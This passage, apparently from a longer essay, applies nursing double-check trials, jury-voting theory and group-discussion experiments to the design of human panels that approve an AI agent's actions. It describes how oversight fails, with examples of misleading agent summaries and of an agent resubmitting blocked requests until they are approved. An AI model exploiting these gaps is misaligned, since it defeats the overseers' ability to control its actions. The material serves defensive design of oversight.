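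Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues tested the practice in a randomised trial published in 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared doses that contained a total of 640 planted errors. Each nurse sometimes checked alone and sometimes in a pair whose members had to check separately.

| Nurses | Errors found alone | Errors found in pairs | Expected in pairs if independent |
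|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Pairs of experienced nurses caught close to the number of errors expected if each nurse missed errors independently. Less experienced nurses did not detect significantly more errors with a partner, partly because they made less effort. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, which suggests that their detection rate as first checker was about 58%. Two people who each independently catch 58% of errors would together catch 82%, but these pairs caught only 67%. Either the second nurse made even less effort than the first, or the two were missing the same errors. The published summary does not distinguish between these explanations.

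On real wards, nurses rarely check doses independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses, but they checked independently for only 36 (1%). In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the dose to expect. These double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, but nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in general.

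Older studies are inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found only three of good quality, one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. A large Australian trial from 1992, covering 129,234 doses, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 without, but it relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes. In a 2018 simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the double-check group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-check group. If two nurses each had a 9% chance of noticing the error independently, at least one would notice it 17% of the time. The double-check group may have exceeded that because it was handling insulin, while the single-check group was handling a different drug.

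Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She cites an American intensive care unit that did so for high-risk drugs, monitored 4,417 children over 40 months, and saw no increase in errors or deaths. The trial she helped to run is more favourable to double-checking than her article suggests, at least for experienced nurses who check separately. But nurses told the researchers that they could not do this on a busy ward, and a rule that people cannot follow as intended will not deliver the benefits it had in a simulation. Organisations that require two approvals for an agent's action should expect their reviewers to drift away from checking separately too. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a check documented in hospital records may not have been independent, and an approval log will likewise show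 two names either way.

### Making overseers less alike

The most direct remedy for a misleading summary is to give overseers separate evidence. In the earlier example, three overseers with vetoes who all read the agent's summary approved 18.3% of harmful requests. If one of them instead read the raw log of the agent's commands, and also caught 70% of harmful requests whether or not the summary was misleading, the three would approve 6.3%. If the log reader caught only half of the harmful requests, they would approve 10.5%. When overseers have a veto, adding a weaker judge with different evidence can prevent more false approvals than adding a third good judge with the same evidence.

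Under majority rule, the panel in this example still approves 26.4% of harmful requests after an equally good reader of the log replaces one reader of the summary, because the two who read the same misleading summary outvote the one who read the log. An organisation that varies its overseers' evidence therefore also needs a rule that lets a single overseer stop the action, or at least send it for further review. This will cause more false blocks, since overseers who judge differently will also object to different safe requests.

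These figures come from a calculation that the experiments test only indirectly. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better information clearly reduced false approvals by single reviewers, but the study did not test whether members of a panel should have different information. Choosing overseers from different professions may also reduce shared mistakes. An engineer and a lawyer are unlikely to have all the same blind spots, though both will be misled if they read the same faulty summary. Adding radiographers to pairs of Dutch radiologists increased the number of cancers found, but it also made the panel larger, so the benefit may not have come from the difference in training.

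Hiding votes until everyone has answered prevents copying and takes little effort. English mammogram readers were less likely to disagree with a recall when they could see the first reader's answer, and the chemical inspectors relaxed after seeing how well their predecessors had done. But hiding votes cannot correct misleading evidence that everyone shares, and it does not guarantee effort. In the experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, partitions separated the partners and neither could see what the other had found, but simply knowing that someone else was responsible was enough to make both check less than people working alone.

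Individual feedback has the best experimental support as a remedy for reduced effort, because Cymek's 2018 experiments tested it directly and it restored the advantage of having two people. To give such feedback, an organisation needs to know which requests each overseer judged wrongly, and it can learn this from planted requests. But each experiment lasted only one session, and participants expected feedback they had not yet received, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of routine approvals.

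### Measuring correlation from past votes

Planted harmful requests can also reveal whether overseers miss the same dangers. The simplest test is to count how many planted requests the whole panel approves. If three overseers each approve 30% of 20 planted requests and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of unanimous approvals is about 0.5. In the model with half the judgments shared, it is about 3.3. Three or more unanimous approvals would occur less than 2% of the time if mistakes were independent, so even a small test can expose a serious problem. But 20 requests are too few to measure the correlation precisely. The estimate for a pair of overseers has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, and reducing that to ±0.14 takes about 200 requests.

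The planted requests need to resemble the dangers that might fool every overseer. If they are all obviously destructive commands with accurate summaries, the overseers may catch them easily but still all miss actions that the agent describes misleadingly. Some planted requests should therefore have a summary that omits the danger, with evidence of it where a careful overseer could find it.

Ordinary votes can also help reveal shared mistakes, even though nobody knows the right answers. In the running example, independent overseers would all block the same request only about 4 times in 1,000. If half their judgments were shared, they would do so about 55 times in 1,000, and about 50 of those requests would be safe. A high count could also mean that harmful requests are more common than the organisation thought, so someone has to investigate a sample of the blocked requests. This method reveals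 shared false blocks much more readily than shared false approvals, because so few ordinary requests are harmful. Overseers who block the same safe requests may not approve the same harmful ones.

All these methods require each overseer to answer before seeing anyone else's answer, and they require a log of the individual votes as well as the decision. Asking overseers in turn and stopping once the result is certain saves work. But when one overseer can veto a request, stopping early means nobody learns whether the second and third overseers would also have blocked a request that the first one blocked. An organisation can still save most of this work by asking the whole panel only about every planted request and a random sample of the ordinary ones.

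## How a veto changes the way people vote

The calculations so far assume that an overseer with a veto will block an action whenever they notice a danger. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the game theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that requiring juries to be unanimous can give sensible jurors a reason to vote against their own judgment. A panel with vetoes must be unanimous to approve, just as a criminal jury must be unanimous to convict, so convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false approval and acquitting a guilty one to a false block.

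### Why an overseer with doubts might approve

Suppose the three overseers in the running example each have a veto, and one of them sees a worrying detail in a request. Her vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if both of her colleagues approve, because a block from either of them stops the action. She can therefore vote as if she knew that both had approved. In the section on weights, two approvals and one block gave odds of about 127 to 1 that a request is safe, so even counting her doubt, this request is more likely to be safe than an average one. If a harmful action does 50 times as much damage as a safe one does good, she should approve it.

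If it does 500 times as much damage, by the same reasoning she should block. Above the same dividing line of 127, a veto is better than a majority for this panel, because both calculations depend on whether requests with two good signs and one bad one are worth allowing. An overseer who shares the organisation's aims therefore has a reason to approve despite her doubts only if the veto is too strict for the stakes. That is more likely on a large panel. With five overseers, the line rises to about 1,146, since four approvals then count against one doubt.

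Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument rests on five premises:

1. All the overseers want the same result and agree on the stakes.
2. Each has independent evidence, and everyone knows how reliable it is.
3. They vote without seeing or hearing one another.
4. A single block is final.
5. Each overseer thinks only about the case in which their own vote matters, and correctly predicts how the others vote.

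### How often doubters approve

If doubters always approved, an approval would reveal nothing, and each doubter would have a reason to block after all. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pattern of voting in which nobody could do better by changing only their own vote. In the one they find, people who see a good sign always approve, while doubters approve just often enough to make approving and blocking equally good for them. If s is the chance that an overseer's sign is right, and d is the chance that a doubter approves, then:

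p_S = s + (1 − s) × d

p_H = (1 − s) + s × d

The two choices are equally good when the other n − 1 approvals are just strong enough to cancel the doubter's own bad sign, given the stakes:

(p_S ÷ p_H)^(n − 1) = B × s ÷ (1 − s)

If signs are right 70% of the time, half of all actions are harmful and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, then B is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. With three overseers, the ratio of p_S to p_H must be the square root of 2.33, or about 1.53, so d is 0.314. Each overseer then approves 52% of harmful actions, and all three approve 14% of them.

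In the table, honest voting means approving after a good sign and blocking after a bad one. Honest voting is an equilibrium under both majority rules but not under either veto.

| Rule | Doubters who approve | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3, honest voting | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 of 3, honest voting | 0% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 of 3, equilibrium | 31.4% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
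| 4 of 6, honest voting | 0% | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| 6 of 6, honest voting | 0% | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| 6 of 6, equilibrium | 65.1% | 18.6% | 48.5% |
| Veto on a very large panel, equilibrium | Nearly 100% | 22.7% | 47.0% |

With six people, raising the requirement from four approvals to six increases false approvals from 7% to 19%. Cates (2025) calls this a jury paradox in *QRE vs Nash equilibrium* and notes that it does not occur with three people, where the stricter rule reduces false approvals from 21.6% to 14%.

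Under majority rule, the rates of both kinds of mistake approach zero as the panel grows. Under a veto, neither does, and the share of harmful actions approved approaches ((1 − s) ÷ (B × s)) raised to the power s ÷ (2s − 1). This is because, in equilibrium, the approvals of a doubter's colleagues must together be just strong enough to cancel one bad sign, however many colleagues there are, so each approval becomes weaker evidence as their number rises. In this example, unanimous approval from a thousand such overseers would be about as informative as one good sign seen by one honest overseer.

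The doubters partly make up for a rule that is too strict. On the earlier measure of a panel's benefit, A − B × H, a panel of six people with vetoes scores 0.12 if they vote honestly and 0.33 in equilibrium, while requiring four approvals instead scores 0.67. The organisation would therefore do better to change the rule than to tell its overseers to vote honestly.

A panel also might not settle into this equilibrium. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) report in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* that the bad result for unanimity depends on unstable equilibria. The three-person equilibrium is easy to upset. If one overseer became slightly more willing to approve, the other two would learn less from that overseer's approvals and would have a reason to block whenever they had doubts. The first would then have a reason to approve everything.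 A panel that voted this way would approve 9% of harmful actions instead of 14%, and would block 51% of safe ones, about the same as before. An overseer who approves everything may be tired or careless, but may also be relying sensibly on two careful colleagues.

### Experiments with three, six and twelve people

In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says the model describes only people's incentives and is "not a claim about how people actually reason". The experiments that tested it had people vote on abstract puzzles, so they are indirect evidence about overseers of AI agents.

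In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) ran four experiments with twelve students each. Each student voted in a group of three or six and had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Votes to convict appear in the table as approvals.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters who approved, veto, three people | 31% | 36% |
| Doubters who approved, veto, six people | 65% | 48% |
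| False approvals, veto, three people | 14% | 19% |
| False approvals, veto, six people | 19% | 3% |
| False approvals, majority, six people | 7% | 30% |

Many doubters did approve, and more did so in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But false approvals under the veto fell as groups grew, instead of rising, and were far less common than under majority rule. Part of that difference comes from the groups using majority rule, which did much worse than predicted.

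The veto protected the six-person groups because unanimous approval becomes much less likely when each person blocks slightly more often. If doubters approve 48% of the time instead of 65%, the formula gives false approvals of 6.6% instead of 18.6%. If people who see a good sign also block by mistake one time in ten, false approvals fall to 5.0%, but the panel blocks 79% of safe actions, compared with 49% in equilibrium. A mistaken block always stops the action, whereas a mistaken approval matters only if everyone else approves too. If each of six people blocks 5% of requests at random, together they block 26% of all requests. Small errors therefore restore the veto's protection against harm but also make it block more safe actions.

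Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the individual votes and the group results with *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err, and expect others to err too. For groups of six, the model gives a false approval rate of 18.7% when approval takes four votes and 6.9% when it takes all six. Cates points out that the researchers set the amount of error separately for each rule to fit the data, so the model's match with the results is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

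In larger groups, a veto can lead to no approvals at all. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) tested groups of up to twelve people whose signs were right 75% of the time. Each person earned $4 for a correct group decision, $2 for the equivalent of a false block and nothing for the equivalent of a false approval. The theory predicted that under a veto, people with bad signs would approve 72% of the time. When everyone voted at once, they approved 19% of the time, and people with good signs approved only 78% of the time. At those rates, all twelve would approve a safe action about 4 times in 1,000. No group approved anything in 60 votes, so the groups earned the same as if they had blocked every action without looking at their signs.

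When people voted in turn and could see the earlier votes, doubters approved 56% of the time. These groups approved 17 of 52 safe actions and 4 of 48 harmful ones, and earned an average of $3.14 per decision, compared with $2.96 for blocking everything. In one group, all twelve people approved a harmful action even though eight had private signs against it. Showing overseers the earlier votes can prevent some of the false blocks that a large panel with vetoes produces, but an organisation can then no longer treat unanimous approval as twelve separate judgments. A smaller panel or a lower threshold avoids this problem.

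Anderson and colleagues also tested a rule that required five of six votes. When everyone voted at once, the groups still approved only 2 of 32 safe actions. When members voted one after another, the groups approved 36 of 54 safe actions and 7 of 46 harmful ones.

### Slight doubts and clear dangers

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model allows only two signs, one good and one bad, and every bad sign is equally strong. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) instead lets each juror perceive a full spectrum of signs. Jurors then don't need to vote at random, because each can choose how strong a sign must be to change their vote. According to Di Tillio and colleagues, later work by Duggan and Martinelli shows that large unanimous juries reach the right verdict if jurors can receive arbitrarily strong signs of innocence (for an agent's action, signs of danger). Di Tillio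 and colleagues conclude that the failure is "not a general problem with unanimity".

In the running example, two approvals multiply the odds of safety by 9, which outweighs a doubt that divides them by 7. But suppose an overseer notices a command to delete the production database, and such commands are 1,000 times as common in harmful requests as in safe ones. The odds then drop to about 0.9 to 1 even if both colleagues approve, so the overseer should block at almost any realistic stakes. Pivotal reasoning therefore mainly suppresses slight doubts. This is still a serious loss when a slight doubt is the only sign of danger, as it could be when an agent sends an innocuous-looking file to an approved recipient.

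An organisation can let overseers record a doubt without using a veto. Under majority rule with veto power, an action needs a majority, and any member can also veto it. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* describes an argument by Bouton and colleagues (2018) that this rule is better than unanimity when members sometimes have a private preference against one of the options.

In this invented example, each of three overseers sees nothing wrong in 80% of safe requests, has a slight doubt about 19% and sees a clear danger in 1%. For harmful requests, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%.

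| What stops the action | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer with any doubt | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| One overseer who sees a clear danger | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| Two overseers with any doubt | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| One who sees a clear danger, or two with any doubt | 5.6% | 12.3% |

Majority rule with a veto, shown in the last row, nearly halves false approvals compared with a plain majority, but blocks about two more safe requests in every hundred. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, it is the best of the four rules when a harmful action does between about 58 and 752 times as much damage as a safe one does good. The rule needs an approval screen with three buttons instead of two, and overseers who reserve the veto for clear dangers.

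### Coughlan's defence of unanimity

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) objects that real juries can fail to reach a verdict and that jurors can talk before voting. It shows that adding either feature to the model makes honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that requiring unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a rule that Povilonis (2026) calls "symmetrical unanimity". If the jurors cannot agree, the jury is hung and another jury may hear the case, so one juror's vote to acquit does not free the defendant. One vote can also decide the outcome when everyone else wants to acquit, so a juror who has doubts but votes to convict risks preventing a correct acquittal.

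A veto on an agent's action usually lacks this feature, because one block is enough to refuse the request. An organisation could add it by sending every split vote to a new panel of three until a panel agrees. With signs that are right 70% of the time, a panel of honest voters is unanimous 37% of the time, and is right in 93% of those cases. If two members have approved an action and the third has doubts, the action is safe with probability 70%. The doubter should still block it, because that passes the decision to later panels, which will be right 93% of the time. The procedure takes about eight reviews per action on average. Nine overseers who voted once by majority would be right 90% of the time, so the repeated panels are more accurate with slightly fewer reviews, but they could take much longer.

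This calculation assumes that a new panel does not know about the earlier split. Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, show that if the panel does know, voting on one's own evidence alone is not an equilibrium unless that evidence is equally accurate for guilt and innocence. Overseers of agents are unlikely to meet that condition, and those in the running example do not. Three of them split on 27% of safe requests but 63% of harmful ones, so a split is evidence of harm and lowers the odds that a request is safe from 99 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Takagi's dissertation, *Political Economy of Committee Voting and Its Application* (2012), which also covers this research, adds that if later jurors learn how many people voted each way, this kind of voting is not an equilibrium whatever the accuracies are.

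If only split votes go to a second panel, its members will know that the first one disagreed. They may still decide well, because the disagreement is useful evidence, but Coughlan's result no longer guarantees honest voting. Letting an agent rephrase and resubmit a blocked request reduces the harm from wrongly blocking it, but also gives harmful requests another chance to be approved. If three honest overseers with vetoes approve 2.7% of harmful requests, and each attempt gets an independent review, an agent that can try up to ten times would get a harmful request approved 24% of the time.

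Coughlan's other addition is a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If the overseers all report their signs honestly, they have the same evidence. If they also have the same aims, they will agree on what to do, so nobody gains by misreporting. In the three-person case where false approvals and false blocks are equally bad, they would approve whenever at least two signs were good. Both error rates would be 21.6%, whether the formal rule was a majority or a veto. Software could run the poll by asking each overseer privately for their evidence, then applying the threshold that suits the stakes.

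The poll depends heavily on members sharing the same aims. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) explain in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* that in Coughlan's model, if there is even a tiny chance that members would disagree after sharing all their evidence, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose two engineers would allow an action with two good signs out of three, but a compliance officer with a veto would insist on three. An engineer who sees a bad sign knows that reporting it will lead the officer to block the action. If the other two signs are good, the engineer wants the action to go ahead, so they have a reason to report a good sign instead.

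Later theorists found conditions under which polls are honest even among people with different aims. In one model, members are unsure what the others want. In the model by Deimen and colleagues, evidence is more convincing when its details fit together, so a person who lies cannot be sure which way the lie will push the decision. Neither result applies when the decision must be unanimous. Theory therefore gives the least support for honest polls among people with conflicting aims when everyone on the panel has a veto, although Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that people in experiments shared information much more honestly than such theories imply.

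### Misjudging one's colleagues

Pivotal reasoning also requires overseers to know how good their colleagues are. Suppose an overseer doubts that a command is safe, and her two colleagues judge like Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and, by assumption, 97% of safe ones. If she is as inattentive as they are on average, her doubt divides the odds that the command is safe by about 4.5, while their two approvals multiply those odds by only 1.26. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, the odds that this one is safe are then about 28 to 1. If a harmful command does 100 times as much damage as a safe one does good, she should block it.

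If she wrongly believes her colleagues are as careful as the overseers in the running example, she multiplies the odds by 9 instead, reaches about 197 to 1 and approves. The veto fails here even though she noticed the danger and reasoned correctly from what she believed. Overseers could easily make this mistake, since people in the studies described earlier were poor at judging one another's accuracy, and colleagues who approve nearly everything look much the same as colleagues who see nothing wrong.

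Knowing that the quality of their evidence is uncertain may not help overseers either. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes a model by Ellis (2016) in which jurors lack confidence in their information, so whatever evidence they see, they still find it plausible that the probability of innocence is above one half and plausible that it is below. In one equilibrium, every juror votes each way with equal probability, regardless of the evidence. Under a veto, three overseers who voted like this would approve one in eight requests, whether the requests were safe or harmful. This is an extreme possibility in a theoretical model, and there is no evidence that overseers behave this way.

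An organisation that plants harmful requests as tests can at least tell its overseers how many of these requests their colleagues miss. That number matters more than the approvals when an overseer has doubts about an action and must decide whether to trust two colleagues who approved it.

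## Whether overseers should talk before they vote

An overseer who has doubts about a request could ask her colleagues how carefully they looked at it. Talking lets overseers combine what they know, but it also lets one person's mistake spread to the others, so it is not obvious that an organisation should encourage it.

Overseers can vote in four main ways. In *independent voting*, each overseer answers without seeing or hearing the others. In *sequential voting*, overseers answer in turn and see the earlier votes, but not the reasons for them. In *free discussion*, they talk however they like and then vote. In a *structured exchange*, they each vote privately, explain their reasons to one another and vote again, and only the second vote counts. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements on panels that oversee AI agents. The evidence comes from students and online volunteers who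 guessed the contents of jars, chose between job candidates or judged whether statements were true.

### When each person has one clue

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) is the best-known test of discussion under different voting rules. Its 549 subjects worked in groups of nine to guess which of two jars was in use. Each saw a private clue that was right 70% of the time. An answer needed five, seven or nine votes, depending on the rule, and some groups could chat before voting.

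A calculation shows why the rules should matter less when people talk. Suppose nine overseers each have a clue of this quality about an agent's action and vote according to their own clue.

| Approvals required | Safe actions approved | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

If the nine overseers want the same result and tell one another their clues before voting, they will agree on what to do under any of these rules, as in Coughlan's straw poll. When harmful and safe actions are equally common, and approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a safe one, they would follow the majority of the clues. They would then approve 90% of safe actions and 10% of harmful ones, whether the rule required five votes or nine.

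The experiment's results broadly fit this reasoning. Without chat, the voting rules led to different decisions, in the directions that theory predicts when it accounts for strategic voting. With chat, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Discussion also helped groups whose members had conflicting interests because of how they were paid, and people generally revealed their clues truthfully.

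Talking before voting has mixed results for an organisation that gives overseers vetoes because harm would be serious. In the calculation, talking before a vote that must be unanimous increases harmful approvals from almost none to 10%, because the overseers settle on a common standard and then all vote the same way. Their protection against harm then depends much more on that standard than on the number of votes required. Overseers who talk therefore need to know how much worse a false approval is than a false block.

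People also have to be willing to talk. Puca, Saral and Sepe (*The Value of Consensus*, 2023) ran a similar experiment with 485 people in groups of five, who could choose whether to chat. In some sessions, each second of chat cost them money. The table shows the share of groups that chose the answer best supported by their combined clues.

| Cost of talking | Majority groups that talked | Majority groups choosing the best-supported answer | Veto groups that talked | Veto groups choosing the best-supported answer |
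|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| Low | 49% | 76% | 33% | 77% |
| High | 53% | 87% | 7% | 71% |

When one member had a better clue than the others, the gap between the two rules grew from about 5 percentage points with free talk to 37 at the high cost. When talking cost money, the veto groups rarely did it, partly because all five members had to agree to start a chat and any one of them could end it. In a third set of groups, any one member could start a chat, and everyone had to agree before the group could decide either way. At least 99% of these groups talked, even at the high cost. Overseers' time also costs money, so an organisation that wants them to confer should let any one of them start a discussion.

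### Hidden profiles

Participants in these experiments could share a clue in one short message, such as "I have a blue signal". In the free chats that Puca and colleagues recorded, nearly every group shared its clues, and the average conversation lasted under 90 seconds. But overseers of an AI agent may each know dozens of facts about a system, including some their colleagues don't, and may not realise which ones matter.

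Psychologists study this problem with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which the group's combined information favours one option but the information each member holds favours another. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

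In other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group together still had all the information about A, and the experimenters had warned the students that their information might differ. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A. Across the whole experiment, 31 groups had a candidate whom at least three of the four members preferred beforehand, and 30 of them chose that candidate.

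Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows, because more people could mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that groups repeat shared arguments more often, and that people fail to correct for how this repetition influences their judgment.

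Later research suggests the problem is large and persistent. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. Even when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes rated each fact and offered money for choosing the best option, groups chose it less often than they would have by guessing.

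Even a complete exchange of facts may not help overseers who have already formed a preference. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and then a transcript of a discussion that covered everything. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, even though no group was pressuring them or leaving facts out. People seem to judge new facts in light of the preference they already have.

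### A request with three separate warning signs

Suppose an agent asks to delete an old storage folder. All three overseers read in the agent's summary that no program has opened the folder for 90 days and that it is on the team's clean-up list. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

- An engineer knows that a billing program which runs once a year is due next week.
- An accountant knows that auditors have asked for last year's invoices, but not where the invoices are.
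- A backup administrator knows that last month's backup skipped some old folders.

Together, these facts suggest that the folder may contain the only copy of records the company is about to need, though none of them is alarming alone.

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a request is safe before anyone reads it. Each reassuring fact in the summary is twice as common among safe requests as among harmful ones, and each warning sign is four times as common among harmful ones. If the facts are independent evidence, the summary raises the odds to 396 to 1, and an overseer who also knows one warning sign puts them at 99 to 1. Overseers who share all three signs put them at only about 6 to 1. If a harmful deletion does 50 times as much damage as a safe one does good, each overseer should approve on their own evidence, but all three should block once they have shared it.

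If they voted independently, they would all approve, so no voting threshold would stop the deletion, even one that let a single overseer veto it. Weighting the votes differently wouldn't help, because nobody votes to block. Meyen and colleagues make a similar point about a criminal case in which three investigators all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Weighting their votes by confidence gives a guilty verdict, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

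In the deletion example, one remark could be enough to stop the action. If the accountant mentions the invoices, the engineer and the administrator each know two warning signs, which lowers the odds to about 25 to 1. Both should then block, and two blocks are enough under either a majority rule or a veto.

It is less certain that anyone will make the remark. If each overseer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact in the shared summary, which all three know, comes up 66% of the time. Each warning sign, which only one overseer knows, comes up 30% of the time, and at least one of the three signs comes up 66% of the time. But all three overseers are inclined to approve, so they may mostly mention reasons for approving. If the chance of mentioning a warning sign is only 10%, all three signs go unmentioned 73% of the time, and the overseers could leave the discussion more confident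 than before.

That increase in confidence is an example of *group polarisation*, the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further after discussion. It can be justified. Stasser and Titus describe a case in which three people each know five arguments for an option and four against, but one of the five is different for each person. Together they know seven for and four against, which is a good reason to become more confident. In their experiment, though, the arguments people hadn't heard were against the option they leaned towards. Where the information was arranged to favour candidate B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

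### Cascades and copied mistakes

Letting overseers see earlier votes without the reasons gives them even less information. Suppose nine overseers vote in turn, and each sees their own sign of whether the action is safe, which is right 70% of the time. Safe and harmful actions are equally common, and approving a harmful action is as bad as rejecting a safe one. If the first two overseers approve, the third should approve even if their own sign suggests harm, because the two approvals outweigh it. The fourth learns nothing from the third's vote, since the third would approve either way, so the fourth and everyone after should also approve regardless of their own signs. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

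In this example, the first two overseers are both wrong 9% of the time, both right 49% and split 42%. After a split, the next two vote as if they were the first. The majority decision of all nine is wrong about 16% of the time. If they voted independently, it would be wrong 10% of the time, and five independent overseers would do about as well as nine who see one another's votes. Real people don't follow this reasoning exactly, but copying can still override most members' private evidence. When Anderson, Holt and colleagues had groups vote in turn under a veto, one group of twelve approved a harmful action although eight members had private signs against it.

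Free discussion can also make votes less independent, even while it improves each person's judgment. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. The students voted in groups of five under majority rule, and in some sessions they could first chat for up to three minutes. A statement counted as easy if more than 60% of students had leaned toward the correct answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% had.

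| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Without chat, the group results are close to what independent votes would produce. On easy statements, five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time reach the right majority decision about 92% of the time. After chat, individual accuracy rose to 81%. Independent votes at that accuracy would have made the groups right 95% of the time, but they were right only 83% of the time. At every level of difficulty, a group that had talked was about as accurate as one of its members, because the students had in effect made up their minds together.

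Losing independence is harmful when most people would have been right, because a majority vote would have overruled the few who were wrong. It does less damage when most would have been wrong, and on hard statements reasoning together doubled the groups' accuracy. Burdea and Woon treat the comparison by difficulty as exploratory, since they couldn't know in advance which statements the students would find hard. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer reached a compatible conclusion in their 1996 review of research on bias. They found that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends on how strong the bias is among the members and, above all, on how the group turns their opinions into a decision.

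Reviewers of agents' actions tend to judge safe requests well and harmful ones badly, as did those who saw an ordinary approval prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If talking affects overseers as it affected these students, overseers who talk before a majority vote would catch more harmful actions but also block more safe ones. That could be worthwhile when the stakes are high. But political statements are very different from permission requests, and the students had no special knowledge to hide or share.

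### Why the experiments disagree

Discussion improved decisions in the jar experiments but failed badly with hidden profiles, mainly because the experimenters distributed the information differently. In the jar experiments, each person had one clue of known strength and knew that the others had one too, so counting the clues gave the answer. In a hidden profile, people have many facts of unclear importance, and the facts they all have in common favor the wrong choice.

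An AI agent's requests can resemble either task. Three overseers who have separately run the same test on a proposed change can report their results in seconds. The situation is much closer to a hidden profile if one overseer knows the law, another the database and the third the customers, and all three have read a reassuring summary.

How well the overseers know each other also matters. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (*Group composition and decision making*) found that groups of strangers were best at identifying the culprit in a mystery when everyone had the same clues. When individual members held critical clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended just to combine their opinions. Most discussion experiments use strangers, so they may underestimate how well colleagues share what they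 know.

However, colleagues may differ in skill and rank. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that pairs with similar ability in a visual task gained from deciding together, while pairs with unequal ability did worse together than their better member did alone. An overseer may also hesitate to contradict a manager who wants the change finished by Friday. The jar experiments did not include this pressure, since they had no managers and no participants with work awaiting the group's approval.

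### Structured exchange

A structured exchange is meant to record what people think before they influence one another, and then to bring out what each of them knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 138 groups of three online volunteers. Each person voted privately for one of three job candidates, chatted with the others for at least five minutes and then voted privately again. In this hidden-profile task, each member's information favoured a different candidate and included two facts about each candidate that the others lacked.

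Without further help, all three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups. On average, the groups mentioned only 1.7 (28%) of the six facts about that candidate that individual members held. Voting before and after a discussion therefore did not by itself get people to share what they knew.

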